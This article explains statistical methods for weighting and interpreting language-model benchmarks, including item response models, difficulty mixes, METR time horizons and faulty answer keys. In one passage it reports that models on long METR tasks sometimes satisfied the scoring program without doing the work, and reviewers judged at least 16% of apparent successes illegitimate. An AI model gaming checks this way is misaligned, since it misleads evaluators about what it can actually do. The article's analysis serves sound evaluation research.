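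The discriminations almost certainly differ, but there may be too little data to estimate by how much, which would reconcile the two results. Letting discrimination vary adds one parameter per item, so a benchmark with 1,318 items needs 1,318 more parameters, estimated from about 170 test takers. The 2PL had the better BIC on only one benchmark, the shortest, which has 200 items.

The researchers chose the two-parameter logistic model (2PL) partly because the fitted discriminations varied tenfold. Some of that variation must be noise, because even with priors, the items that looked most discriminating in one half of the models lost a quarter to a third of their advantage in the other half.

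Dhar and colleagues also found that the 2PL fits better. Average misfit across the eleven language versions of their mathematics problems fell from 0.426 under the Rasch model to 0.389 under the 2PL. Adding a guessing parameter left it at 0.389, which is not surprising for problems with numerical answers. But the discriminations agreed so poorly between languages that an evaluator who estimated them in English would learn little about which items discriminate best in Bengali.

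The choice hardly matters for ranking models on a complete table. It matters much more for choosing items, where the 2PL has an advantage because information grows with the square of discrimination. An item with ten times the discrimination can be a hundred times as informative. But a program that searches thousands of items for the highest discriminations will also pick items whose estimates are too high by chance, so priors are more important for adaptive benchmarks than for ordinary rankings.

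### One ability or several?

The assumption that one ability explains all the answers is more doubtful. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated each language model's ability separately on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the results. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three 77%. The paper calls the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

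Some of the benchmarks reward opposite tendencies. HarmBench rewards refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HarmBench and zero on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the two scores therefore hides most of what they measure, and weighting the individual items better would not help.

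Models can also have different strengths within a single benchmark. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two versions of Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven right answers, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug did better on logical deduction. Unless this difference is due to chance, no item response model with a single ability can represent it, because models such as the Rasch model and the 2PL give the abler test taker a higher probability of success on every item.

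Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM), which adds one term to the Rasch model:

log-odds of a right answer = θ − b − distance

The software places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map. A model does better on items near it on the map than expected from its general ability, and worse on items far from it.

On the map, the items of a navigation task unexpectedly formed two separate groups, one with the 145 items whose correct answer was "No" and another with the 105 whose answer was "Yes". A model that always answered "No" would score 58% on this task without any ability to navigate. Similar groups appeared in other tasks and benchmarks, and the grouping was stronger when the evaluators scored the option's letter instead of its text.

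Luo and colleagues then estimated how much of each model's score came from doing well on items with particular correct answers. Two models in their data differed by 14 right answers out of 5,761. When the researchers removed only this contribution, the two models moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. This change was far larger than the one produced by reweighting the items, and it had nothing to do with item difficulty.

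Even a single factor that fits well may not measure what its name suggests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) asks whether benchmark scores have what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that they reflect the capabilities they are supposed to measure. Larger models do better on nearly every task, so a factor extracted from their scores tends to follow their number of parameters. Researchers may then interpret the factor as reasoning ability when it mostly reflects model size.

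In Kearns's alternative, a model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores, with some measurement error. On Open LLM Leaderboard data, this approach fitted better than ordinary factor models by criteria that penalise complexity, and predicted results on unseen tasks better than methods based on size and performance trends. A factor that follows size can still rank models sensibly, since size contributes to capability, but it is less useful for explaining why one model is better than another of the same size.

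Multidimensional models, the obvious remedy, need even more data. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated several abilities directly from individual answers, some versions had around 25,000 parameters for only 134 language models. Some of its criteria favoured two abilities and others three, though all rejected a single ability. The researchers therefore preferred to estimate one ability per benchmark first and then study how those abilities were related.

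LSIRM is a more cautious alternative that keeps the Rasch model's equal discrimination and uses the map to show where a general score is misleading. An evaluator still has to decide which differences should count. A tendency to answer "No" is clearly not navigation skill, but logical deduction is a real ability, and someone choosing a language model for legal work may want to give it more weight.

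A general scale is still useful for tracking progress over several years, when models differ widely and few benchmarks last the whole time. It is a much weaker guide to particular jobs. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and in November 2026 it tried six language models on its own staff's work. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

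## Choosing how much easy and hard work a benchmark should contain

Someone choosing a language model for a job needs to know how often the model would succeed at it, which depends on how much of the work is easy and how much is hard. Weights can describe this mix. A weight of 5 on a hard question then means only that such tasks are five times as common in the job as in the benchmark. It doesn't imply that solving them deserves a reward or reveals more about ability.

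### A plain average already has weights

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, point out that counting every question equally doesn't avoid the choice of a mix. Place each question on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let s(z) be a model's chance of success at difficulty z. Its expected score on n questions is

score = (s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)) / n

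When every question counts equally, a benchmark score is the model's average success across difficulty levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level. If 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions are easy, they make up 70% of the average, even if nobody intended that.

The mix of easy and hard questions can decide which of two models looks better. Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy questions, 20 medium and 10 hard, while a company's work is 20% easy, 30% medium and 50% hard.

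| | Easy | Middling | Hard | Score on the benchmark | Score on the company's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 76% | 20% | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Model B | 88% | 70% | 35% | 79.1% | 56.1% |

Model A scores higher on the benchmark, but Model B would do better at the company. A is 6 points ahead on easy and medium questions and B is 15 points ahead on hard ones, so B does better overall whenever hard work makes up more than about 29% of the mix.

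### How far a benchmark is from the intended mix

Sun and colleagues measure the mismatch between a benchmark and a target mix by how much of the questions' weight would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one into the other. Statisticians call this the 1-Wasserstein distance. Suppose the easy, middling and hard questions above sit at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Matching the company's mix means moving 40% of the weight from easy to hard, a distance of 0.6, and 10% from easy to middling, a distance of 0.3. The mismatch is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.27.

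Their first theorem limits the error a mismatch can cause. If L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another changes along the difficulty scale, the lead on the benchmark can differ from the lead on the target mix by at most L times the mismatch. When the lead on the target mix is larger than this limit, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

In the example, B's lead rises from −6 to +15 points between difficulties of 0.5 and 0.8, so L is 70 points per unit and the lead can change by at most 70 × 0.27, or about 19 points. It actually changes by 8.4 points, from −3.9 to +4.5. The theorem describes the worst case, and evaluators rarely know L, so they can't judge from the mismatch alone whether a ranking is safe.

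Sun and colleagues calculated the mismatch for 25 benchmarks in seven fields, including mathematics, programming and medicine. They ran 12 language models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on 21 of the benchmarks. For the other four, which test longer tasks such as fixing software, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, adding a guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the estimates to run from 0 for each benchmark's easiest question to 1 for its hardest.

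The target was an even spread of difficulty, chosen without a particular job in mind. Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch with this target of at least 0.10. The largest mismatch was 0.178, for ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. A benchmark with nearly all its questions in the middle of the scale would have a mismatch of about 0.25.

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty from twelve models, which is very few. When they left out one model at a time, the new estimates still correlated with the originals at 0.91 or higher, so no single model determined the results. A different set of twelve could still have produced different estimates.

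### Is an even spread neutral?

Sun and colleagues support the even spread with a second theorem. It covers an evaluator who knows one model's average lead over another across the difficulty scale, but not where on the scale the lead occurs. Only an even spread is certain to show the full average lead, because any uneven mix would understate a lead concentrated where the benchmark has few questions.

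The theorem is correct, but its conclusion follows largely from how the question is posed. An average across the scale counts every part equally, so an even spread reproduces it best. Sun and colleagues say that the even spread is only a default for evaluators who have no better information, and that an uneven benchmark is fine if it matches its purpose.

The choice of difficulty scale is also a problem. An evaluator could measure difficulty by b from the Rasch model, by the pass rate of an average AI model, or by that AI model's odds of failure, which equal e^b. All three put the questions in the same order and make identical predictions, but they space the questions differently.

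Suppose a benchmark's questions run from b = −3 to b = 3, with those below −1 counting as easy and those above 1 as hard. The table shows what an even spread means on each scale, and how Models A and B would score if they kept their earlier success rates in each band.

| Questions spread evenly by | Easy | Middling | Hard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, b | 33% | 33% | 33% | 63.3% | 64.3% |
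| Pass rate of an average model | 24% | 51% | 24% | 66.7% | 65.8% |
| Odds of failure, e^b | 2% | 12% | 87% | 27.7% | 39.9% |

Model B wins if the questions are evenly spread by the difficulty parameter b, and Model A wins if they are evenly spread by pass rate. The models' answers don't show which spacing is right, so an evaluator who chooses an even spread is still choosing the mix of easy and hard questions.

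Rescaling each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 creates another problem, because the easiest and hardest questions then determine where all the others fall. If a thousand questions are spread evenly between b = −2 and b = 2, the mismatch is practically zero. Adding one question at b = 4 compresses the rest into the lower two-thirds of the scale and raises the mismatch to 0.17, almost as high as ScienceQA's.

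Larger benchmarks also tend to look more uneven. If difficulties follow a bell curve, 30 questions spread along it have a mismatch of about 0.07, and 1,000 questions about 0.13, because the larger set extends further into the extremes of difficulty. This may explain part of the main finding. All ten benchmarks with a mismatch of at least 0.10 have 164 questions or more, and none of the six with 50 or fewer questions reached that level.

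### Reweighting to a target mix

These problems with the scale mostly disappear when the evaluator knows what work the model will do. The evaluator can sort the job's tasks and the benchmark's questions into the same difficulty bands, then weight each question by its band's share of the job divided by its band's share of the benchmark. For the company in the example, an easy question gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, a medium one gets 1.5 and a hard one gets 5.

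The weights can also favour easy questions. If a help desk's requests are 90% easy, 8% middling and 2% hard, the same benchmark needs weights of 1.29, 0.4 and 0.2, so a hard question counts less than a sixth as much as an easy one. The 1 − p formula, by contrast, gives hard questions more weight for both the help desk and the company.

Any set of positive weights, including those from the 1 − p formula, implies some mix of easy and hard work. Suppose the pass rates are 90% on easy questions, 70% on middling ones and 30% on hard ones. On the benchmark with 70 easy, 20 middling and 10 hard questions, the formula gives the same score as a plain average over a mix of 35% easy, 30% middling and 35% hard work. On a benchmark with 10 easy, 20 middling and 70 hard questions, hard work would make up about 88% of the mix. The score therefore still depends on how many questions of each difficulty the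 benchmark's makers happened to include.

Reweighting makes a score more relevant to the job but usually less precise. In the company's case, ten hard questions determine half the score. If Model B has a 35% chance of answering each one correctly, chance variation on those questions alone gives its total score a standard error of 7.5 points, which is larger than its 4.5-point lead. Writing more hard questions would be much better than giving the existing ten more weight.

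Sun and colleagues change the mix by dropping questions, which loses even more information. The benchmark has only ten hard questions, so matching the company's mix exactly would leave at most 20 of the 100.

They tried this method on eight mathematics benchmarks, dropping questions from each to bring it closer to an even spread. They compared each reduced benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the average of the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while dropping the same number of questions at random gave 0.895. More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, where the correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. The correlation didn't improve for three of the eight.

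A benchmark can also match a job's difficulty without matching its content. A law firm may have as much hard work as a mathematics benchmark, but weighting the benchmark's questions differently won't make them test legal skill.

### Gaps that a benchmark can't see into

Weighting can't make up for a range of difficulty in which a benchmark has no questions. Suppose training improves a model only on tasks with difficulties between 0.50 and 0.60, and the benchmark has no tasks in that range. The model's score will stay the same, and the developers may abandon a training method that was working.

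Sun and colleagues prove that the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions limits what a benchmark can detect. If an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, it may fall entirely between two questions, and running the benchmark more often won't reveal it. A wider improvement must include at least one question, so enough repeated runs will detect it.

Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 0.10. AIME24, a set of 30 questions from an American mathematics contest, had a largest gap of 0.179, and its five largest gaps covered half the scale. A largest gap of that size is not very surprising in such a short test, since 30 questions scattered at random would leave one of about 0.14 on average. HumanEval's largest gap, 0.165, is more surprising because it is nearly five times what random scattering of its 164 programming questions would produce.

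To fill the gaps, Sun and colleagues built a system called BenchFill. It targets the difficulty at the middle of a gap and gives a language model existing questions of similar difficulty to rewrite. Another model checks the answers to the new questions, and the original 12 models attempt them so that the system can estimate how hard they are. The best rewrites become examples for the next round, and the process runs for up to eight rounds. At least three human experts check each question before it is added to the benchmark.

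Sun and colleagues used BenchFill to add three questions to each of eight benchmarks. The combined width of the three largest difficulty gaps fell by 21% to 39%, with an average of 33%. Perfect placement of all three questions would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 18%. BenchFill is good at producing questions of a chosen difficulty.

Filling a gap doesn't make the average score much more sensitive, however. If AIME24 grows to 33 questions and training raises a model's success on one of the new ones by 20 percentage points, the average rises by only 0.6 points. To notice such narrow improvements, developers would have to compare the results on each question separately, as the test in Sun and colleagues' proof does.

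If the Rasch model, which Sun and colleagues used to place the questions on a difficulty scale, were exactly right, neither reversed rankings nor hidden improvements would be a serious problem. The abler AI model would do better at every level of difficulty, so changing the mix of easy and hard questions could change the size of its lead but not the order. Raising an AI model's ability by one unit would raise its success rate by at least ten percentage points over a range of about four units of difficulty, which is too broad for a gap in the questions' difficulty to conceal.

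AI models' results don't fit the Rasch model exactly. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of AI models on single questions, the one with the lower overall score did better in 4% to 26% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Much of this must be luck, because each model answered most questions only a few times. The figures therefore don't measure how often a reasonable change in the mix of easy and hard questions would reverse a ranking.

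### Measuring difficulty in human time

A scale based on human effort has units that people already understand. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An employer may not know what a difficulty of 0.6 means, but can usually say whether a task takes ten minutes or two days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as possible, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each language model usually gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results:

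log-odds of success = α − β log₂(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the curve predicts that the model has an even chance of success. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts an 86% chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes, 65% on a one-hour task and 35% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. These times describe the difficulty of the tasks, and the model often finishes them several times faster than a person would.

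The horizon should depend less on the mix of tasks than an average score does. If METR added a hundred two-minute tasks, a strong model's average would rise, but its horizon would hardly change as long as the curve fitted well. The choice of tasks still affects the horizon by changing the shape of the curve, so METR gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones.

METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR's collection had few tasks that the model couldn't do. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that collection.

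METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and estimated, rather than measured, how long they take humans. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

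### What a time horizon leaves out

The time a task takes people isn't an even measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks, using a curve that could bend to fit the data. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A benchmark with tasks spread evenly by human time would contain many tasks of nearly the same difficulty for AI.

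Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures they tried. But when they estimated each system's ability directly, the rescaled estimates almost exactly matched METR's original horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good guide to overall progress on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

The human times are also uncertain. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because people who fail a task would have needed longer than those who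 succeed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

METR expects its task times to be longer than employees who know a project well would need, because the people it hires start without that knowledge. A two-hour task in its collection is closer to two hours of work for a new freelancer.

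Two tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a language model. METR examined GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time people needed was a much weaker predictor of AI success in studies of video understanding and of a wide range of paid work.

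An even chance of success is also too low for many jobs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from May 2026, which estimated that the best public models had a 50% chance of success on tasks about 12 hours long, but an 80% chance only on tasks of 1.5 hours. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

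In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real workplaces. At 80% success, the horizons in Naam's comparison were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from Epoch's capabilities index instead of METR's measurements, so some of the difference may come from the conversion. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

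METR's November update included some tasks that call for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models more easily on tasks whose answers a program can check, so a week of programming may be much easier for a model than a week spent choosing a research question.

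## Whose failures define difficulty

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, while DA-BERTScore measures it by how badly the competing translation systems do. Examiners seldom have to choose whose performance defines difficulty, because the candidates are the obvious group. In a benchmark, the weights differ depending on whether difficulty is measured for people, for the models now on the leaderboard, or for the models that existed when the benchmark was built.

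### A few weak systems can change the order

Suppose twenty systems take a four-item test. System A solves the easy item and the hard one, while System B solves the easy item and both medium ones. Five more systems then join and fail every item. The table gives each item's 1 − p weight before and after they join.

| Item | Solved by | Weight among 20 systems | Weight among 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
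| Easy | 18, including A and B | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Middling | 14, including B | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Middling | 14, including B | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Hard | 4, including A | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| A's score | | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| B's score | | 0.70 | 1.16 |

A led before the newcomers arrived, and B leads afterwards, although neither has changed any answers. If the organisers remove the weak entries from the leaderboard, A leads again. B's developer could even enter five broken systems on purpose to put B ahead.

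Under the 1 − p formula, a system's score is the number of items it solved minus the sum of those items' pass rates. Adding systems that fail every item pushes all the pass rates towards zero, which brings the weighted ranking closer to a ranking by number of items solved. Adding systems that solve every item doesn't change the ranking of the others, because an item's weight is its number of failures divided by the number of systems, so every weight shrinks by the same factor.

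The models on real leaderboards are not carefully chosen. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) took 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. A question's pass rate on such a leaderboard depends partly on which models people like to modify and upload.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, make a failure count for more when a capable model fails. Their method calculates two sets of scores from each other, repeating the steps until both settle:

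model's score ∝ sum over the items it solved of (item's difficulty / number of models that solved the item)

item's difficulty ∝ sum over the models that failed it of (model's score / number of items the model failed)

A weak model's low score is spread over thousands of failures, so the model adds little to the difficulty of any one question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 30 models and 35,550 questions. When they added two copies of each of the ten weakest models, the top twenty models kept their ranks and the others moved by at most two places.

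The range of model sizes in the pool mattered much more. When the pool had only large models, 58% of the questions counted as overly easy, and when it had only small or only medium-sized models, over 30% counted as impossible. With all sizes together, fewer than 3% of the questions were at either extreme.

The method also gives individual strong models a lot of influence. Fifteen models failed one of the questions, and GPT-4o alone accounted for a third of its difficulty, while the seven weakest of the fifteen together accounted for 19%. If GPT-4o failed by chance, the method makes the question look considerably harder than it is.

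### What item response theory corrects

The Rasch model ranks systems by their number of right answers, so B would lead with or without the five weak newcomers. They wouldn't change the difficulty estimates either, because a system can score zero in only one way, by getting every item wrong, and that gives no information about which items are harder. If weak newcomers solve a few items, the software attributes the lower pass rates to their low ability rather than to the items.

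This correction works only if an item has the same place on the ability scale for every group. Psychometricians check this by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when test takers of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. Suppose two model families are equally able, but only one has trained on a website that contains the answer to a question. The question's estimated difficulty will fall between its difficulties for the two families, depending on how many models from each are in the pool. The usual check begins by matching the groups on ability. Dhar and colleagues point out that this matching is a problem when the groups are language versions of a benchmark, because the language itself affects the models' performance.

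Zhang and colleagues found 246 questions, or 0.7% of the total, where a single model family with at least two failing models supplied more than 90% of the difficulty. The Qwen family, which made up about a third of the model pool, accounted for 232 of them. None was among the thousand hardest questions. This is fairly reassuring for a varied pool, though a family could distort a question's difficulty quite badly without reaching 90%.

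Strong models may also fail different items from weak ones. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the failures of 12 models on common-sense questions. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. The similarity measure could explain part of that contrast, because it divides the number of items both models fail by the number that at least one fails. If one model fails 10 items and another fails those 10 and 40 more, their similarity is only 0.2, even though a single scale of difficulty would fit both perfectly.

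Item response theory also can't place an item that every model solves or every model fails, except by relying on a prior.

### Are questions that are hard for people also hard for models?

Studies of this question use two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse: records of which items models fail, and models' judgements of which items people will fail. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) use both. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) uses only models' judgements. The table gives the rank correlations with difficulty for human candidates. The USMLE is the American licensing examination for doctors, and the PANCE is the one for physician assistants.

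| Study | Items | Evidence from models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 667 USMLE | Failures of 21 models | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,385 SAT mathematics | Failures of 21 models | 0.39 |
| Yan and colleagues | 8 programming problems | Failures of 10 models | 0.87 |
| Li and colleagues | 667 USMLE | Judgement, average of 21 models | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | 1,385 SAT mathematics | Judgement, average of 21 models | 0.41 |
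| Xiong and colleagues | 201 USMLE | Judgement, best of 12 models | 0.44 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 158 PANCE | Judgement, best of 12 models | 0.49 |
| Yan and colleagues | 79 programming problems | Judgement of one model | 0.87 |
| Yan and colleagues | 26 programming problems, one teacher's course | Judgement of one model | 0.83 |
| Yan and colleagues | 106 introductory programming problems | Judgement of one model | 0.55 |

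The models' failures on the medical items are almost unrelated to the students'. Much of this is a ceiling effect. Of the third of the medical items that students found hardest, 70% were solved by more than nine in ten models, compared with 32% in mathematics. Items that nearly every model solves can't be reliably ordered by how hard they are for models. Weights based on the students' results would give these items a lot of points, though the items would hardly affect the models' ranking. Items that people find easy and most models fail made up at most 1.3% of each of the four question sets in the study.

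The correlation for programming is much higher, at 0.87, but it comes from only eight problems, five of which all ten models solved. It is high because the three problems that at least one model failed were also the three that the 120 students found hardest, which is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.012). Models and students still had very different success rates. On one problem, nine of the ten models succeeded but only two students did.

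Other studies used more models but had no human test results for comparison. *RIDE* (2025) fitted an item response model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 mathematics questions, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.34 with ratings on a scale designed for human contestants. With only Qwen models, the correlation fell to 0.28. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated difficulty from the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks, and found little or no relation to most of the usual signs of difficulty for people, such as school grade and expert ratings. School grade is a crude measure, though, and people's actual results might have agreed somewhat better with the models'.

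Asking a model to judge difficulty works better than counting failures when the models solve nearly everything. Claude Opus 5 had the best results on both medical examinations, but models tend to underestimate difficulty. When Xiong and colleagues asked for difficulty as a percentile from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Sol's average for the USMLE items was 19. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), ten models also underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination in Brazil. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT 5.4 on a reading and writing test.

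Yan and colleagues' judge did very well on two of the three sets of programming problems, perhaps because it had a reference solution to each problem. But the introductory set contained 13 groups of identical problems, and in five of those groups the judge's ratings differed by one level on a five-level scale.

A model's difficulty ratings cannot replace a record of which items it fails. Li and colleagues calculated how often a model rated an item it had failed as harder than one it had solved. The average was 56%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

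People's opinions about which questions are hard are also different from their results. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people which question in each of 70 pairs was harder. Their method agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, a simple count of failures on 63%, and the Rasch model on 50%. The gap between the last two figures is odd, because Rasch difficulties put the questions in the same order as the failure counts when every model has answered every question. The gap must come from ties or poor estimates, so it isn't good evidence against item response theory.

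### When the models improve

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how quickly a group of test takers can change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

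Suppose the items in a benchmark had pass rates as low as those first scores, and the organisers fixed 1 − p weights at launch. The average weight would be above 0.99, so nearly all the items would count about the same. Eight months later, some items would be easy for the best models and others still out of reach, but the weights would not reflect this because they would be based on models that nobody uses any more.

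The failures also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. With similar software, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Weights calculated from such results would be close to zero for every item and depend on a handful of failures.

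Difficulty labels can go out of date even while a single model is in training. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to read problem difficulty from the internal activations of language models. As they trained a small mathematics model and its accuracy rose, they could read human difficulty labels from it more accurately, but labels based on other models' performance became harder to read.

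### Keeping scores comparable over time

Benchmark makers can set difficulty by testing people once and keeping the result fixed. ARC Prize calibrated its games in controlled tests with human participants, and METR's task times use the same idea. Scores then stay comparable over time, and new models don't change them. But a developer may learn little from this scale about what is hard for models, as on the USMLE, where people's difficulties hardly matched the models'. The scale also becomes less useful for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, so comparing it with that person does little to distinguish it from a better model. The difficulties also depend on who is tested, since a medical question would be much harder for the general public than for medical students.

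Another option is to recalibrate the items regularly, using shared items to connect the old scale to the new one, as the American bar examination does. This keeps the weights relevant to current models. The shared items must be neither too easy nor too hard for either group, which is difficult when models improve this fast. If the items are so easy that a model solves 99 of 100, one more wrong answer lowers its log-odds of success by 0.7 units. Errors also build up, because each recalibration adds a link between scales. If each link adds an independent error of 0.1 units, nine links give an error of 0.3.

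Leaked questions are a more serious problem. Analysts can drop a single leaked item, as the bar examiners do, but if all the shared items have leaked into the training data, nothing will look wrong. Under the Rasch model, making every shared item one unit easier has the same effect on the scores for those items as making the AI models one unit more able.

Evaluators can also keep a fixed reference set of models, like the 12 that Sun and colleagues used, and run them on every new item. Difficulty then always refers to the same group, so adding a system to the leaderboard can't change any other system's score. The ranking of items by difficulty can remain useful for some time. Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, and newer Qwen3 models not used in the calibration did steadily worse as the levels got harder.

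The reference models must remain available, which favours those with downloadable weights over those that a company can withdraw. They also need a wide range of ability. A reference set from March 2026 would have failed most of ARC-AGI-3, so it could not have ranked the levels by difficulty for later models. Adding stronger models solves this, but evaluators must then recalculate the older difficulties and link the old scale to the new one.

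Whichever scale they choose, evaluators can publish every model's answer to every item along with the scores. Other researchers could then recalculate the difficulties for a different group of models, which they can't do from a weighted total.

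## Hard questions and faulty questions

An item that nearly every model fails may be hard, or its answer key may be wrong. In one problem from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, two neighbours each eat 4 apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat altogether in 30 days. The answer is 240, but the key lists 150. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found the item in a multiple-choice version of the test, where 240 isn't an option. If few models pick 150, the item will look hard, and the 1 − p formula will give a large bonus to the models that chose this wrong answer.

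### What five wrong keys do to the scores

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and five have wrong answer keys. The table gives the pass rates among all the models on the leaderboard and the results of two of those models.

| Items | Number | Pass rate | Weight of each | Solved by A | Solved by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 57 | 55 |
| Middling | 25 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 20 | 18 |
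| Hard | 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong key | 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 5 |
| Number solved | | | | 83 | 82 |
| Weighted score | | | | 15.30 | 18.05 |

Model B does worse on every kind of sound item, but its answers match all five wrong keys, perhaps because it saw them in training. It still trails by one point on a simple count. Under the 1 − p formula it wins easily, because each faulty item counts 9.5 times as much as an easy one, and together the faulty items make up almost 20% of the available points. B would still have won if it had matched only three of the wrong keys.

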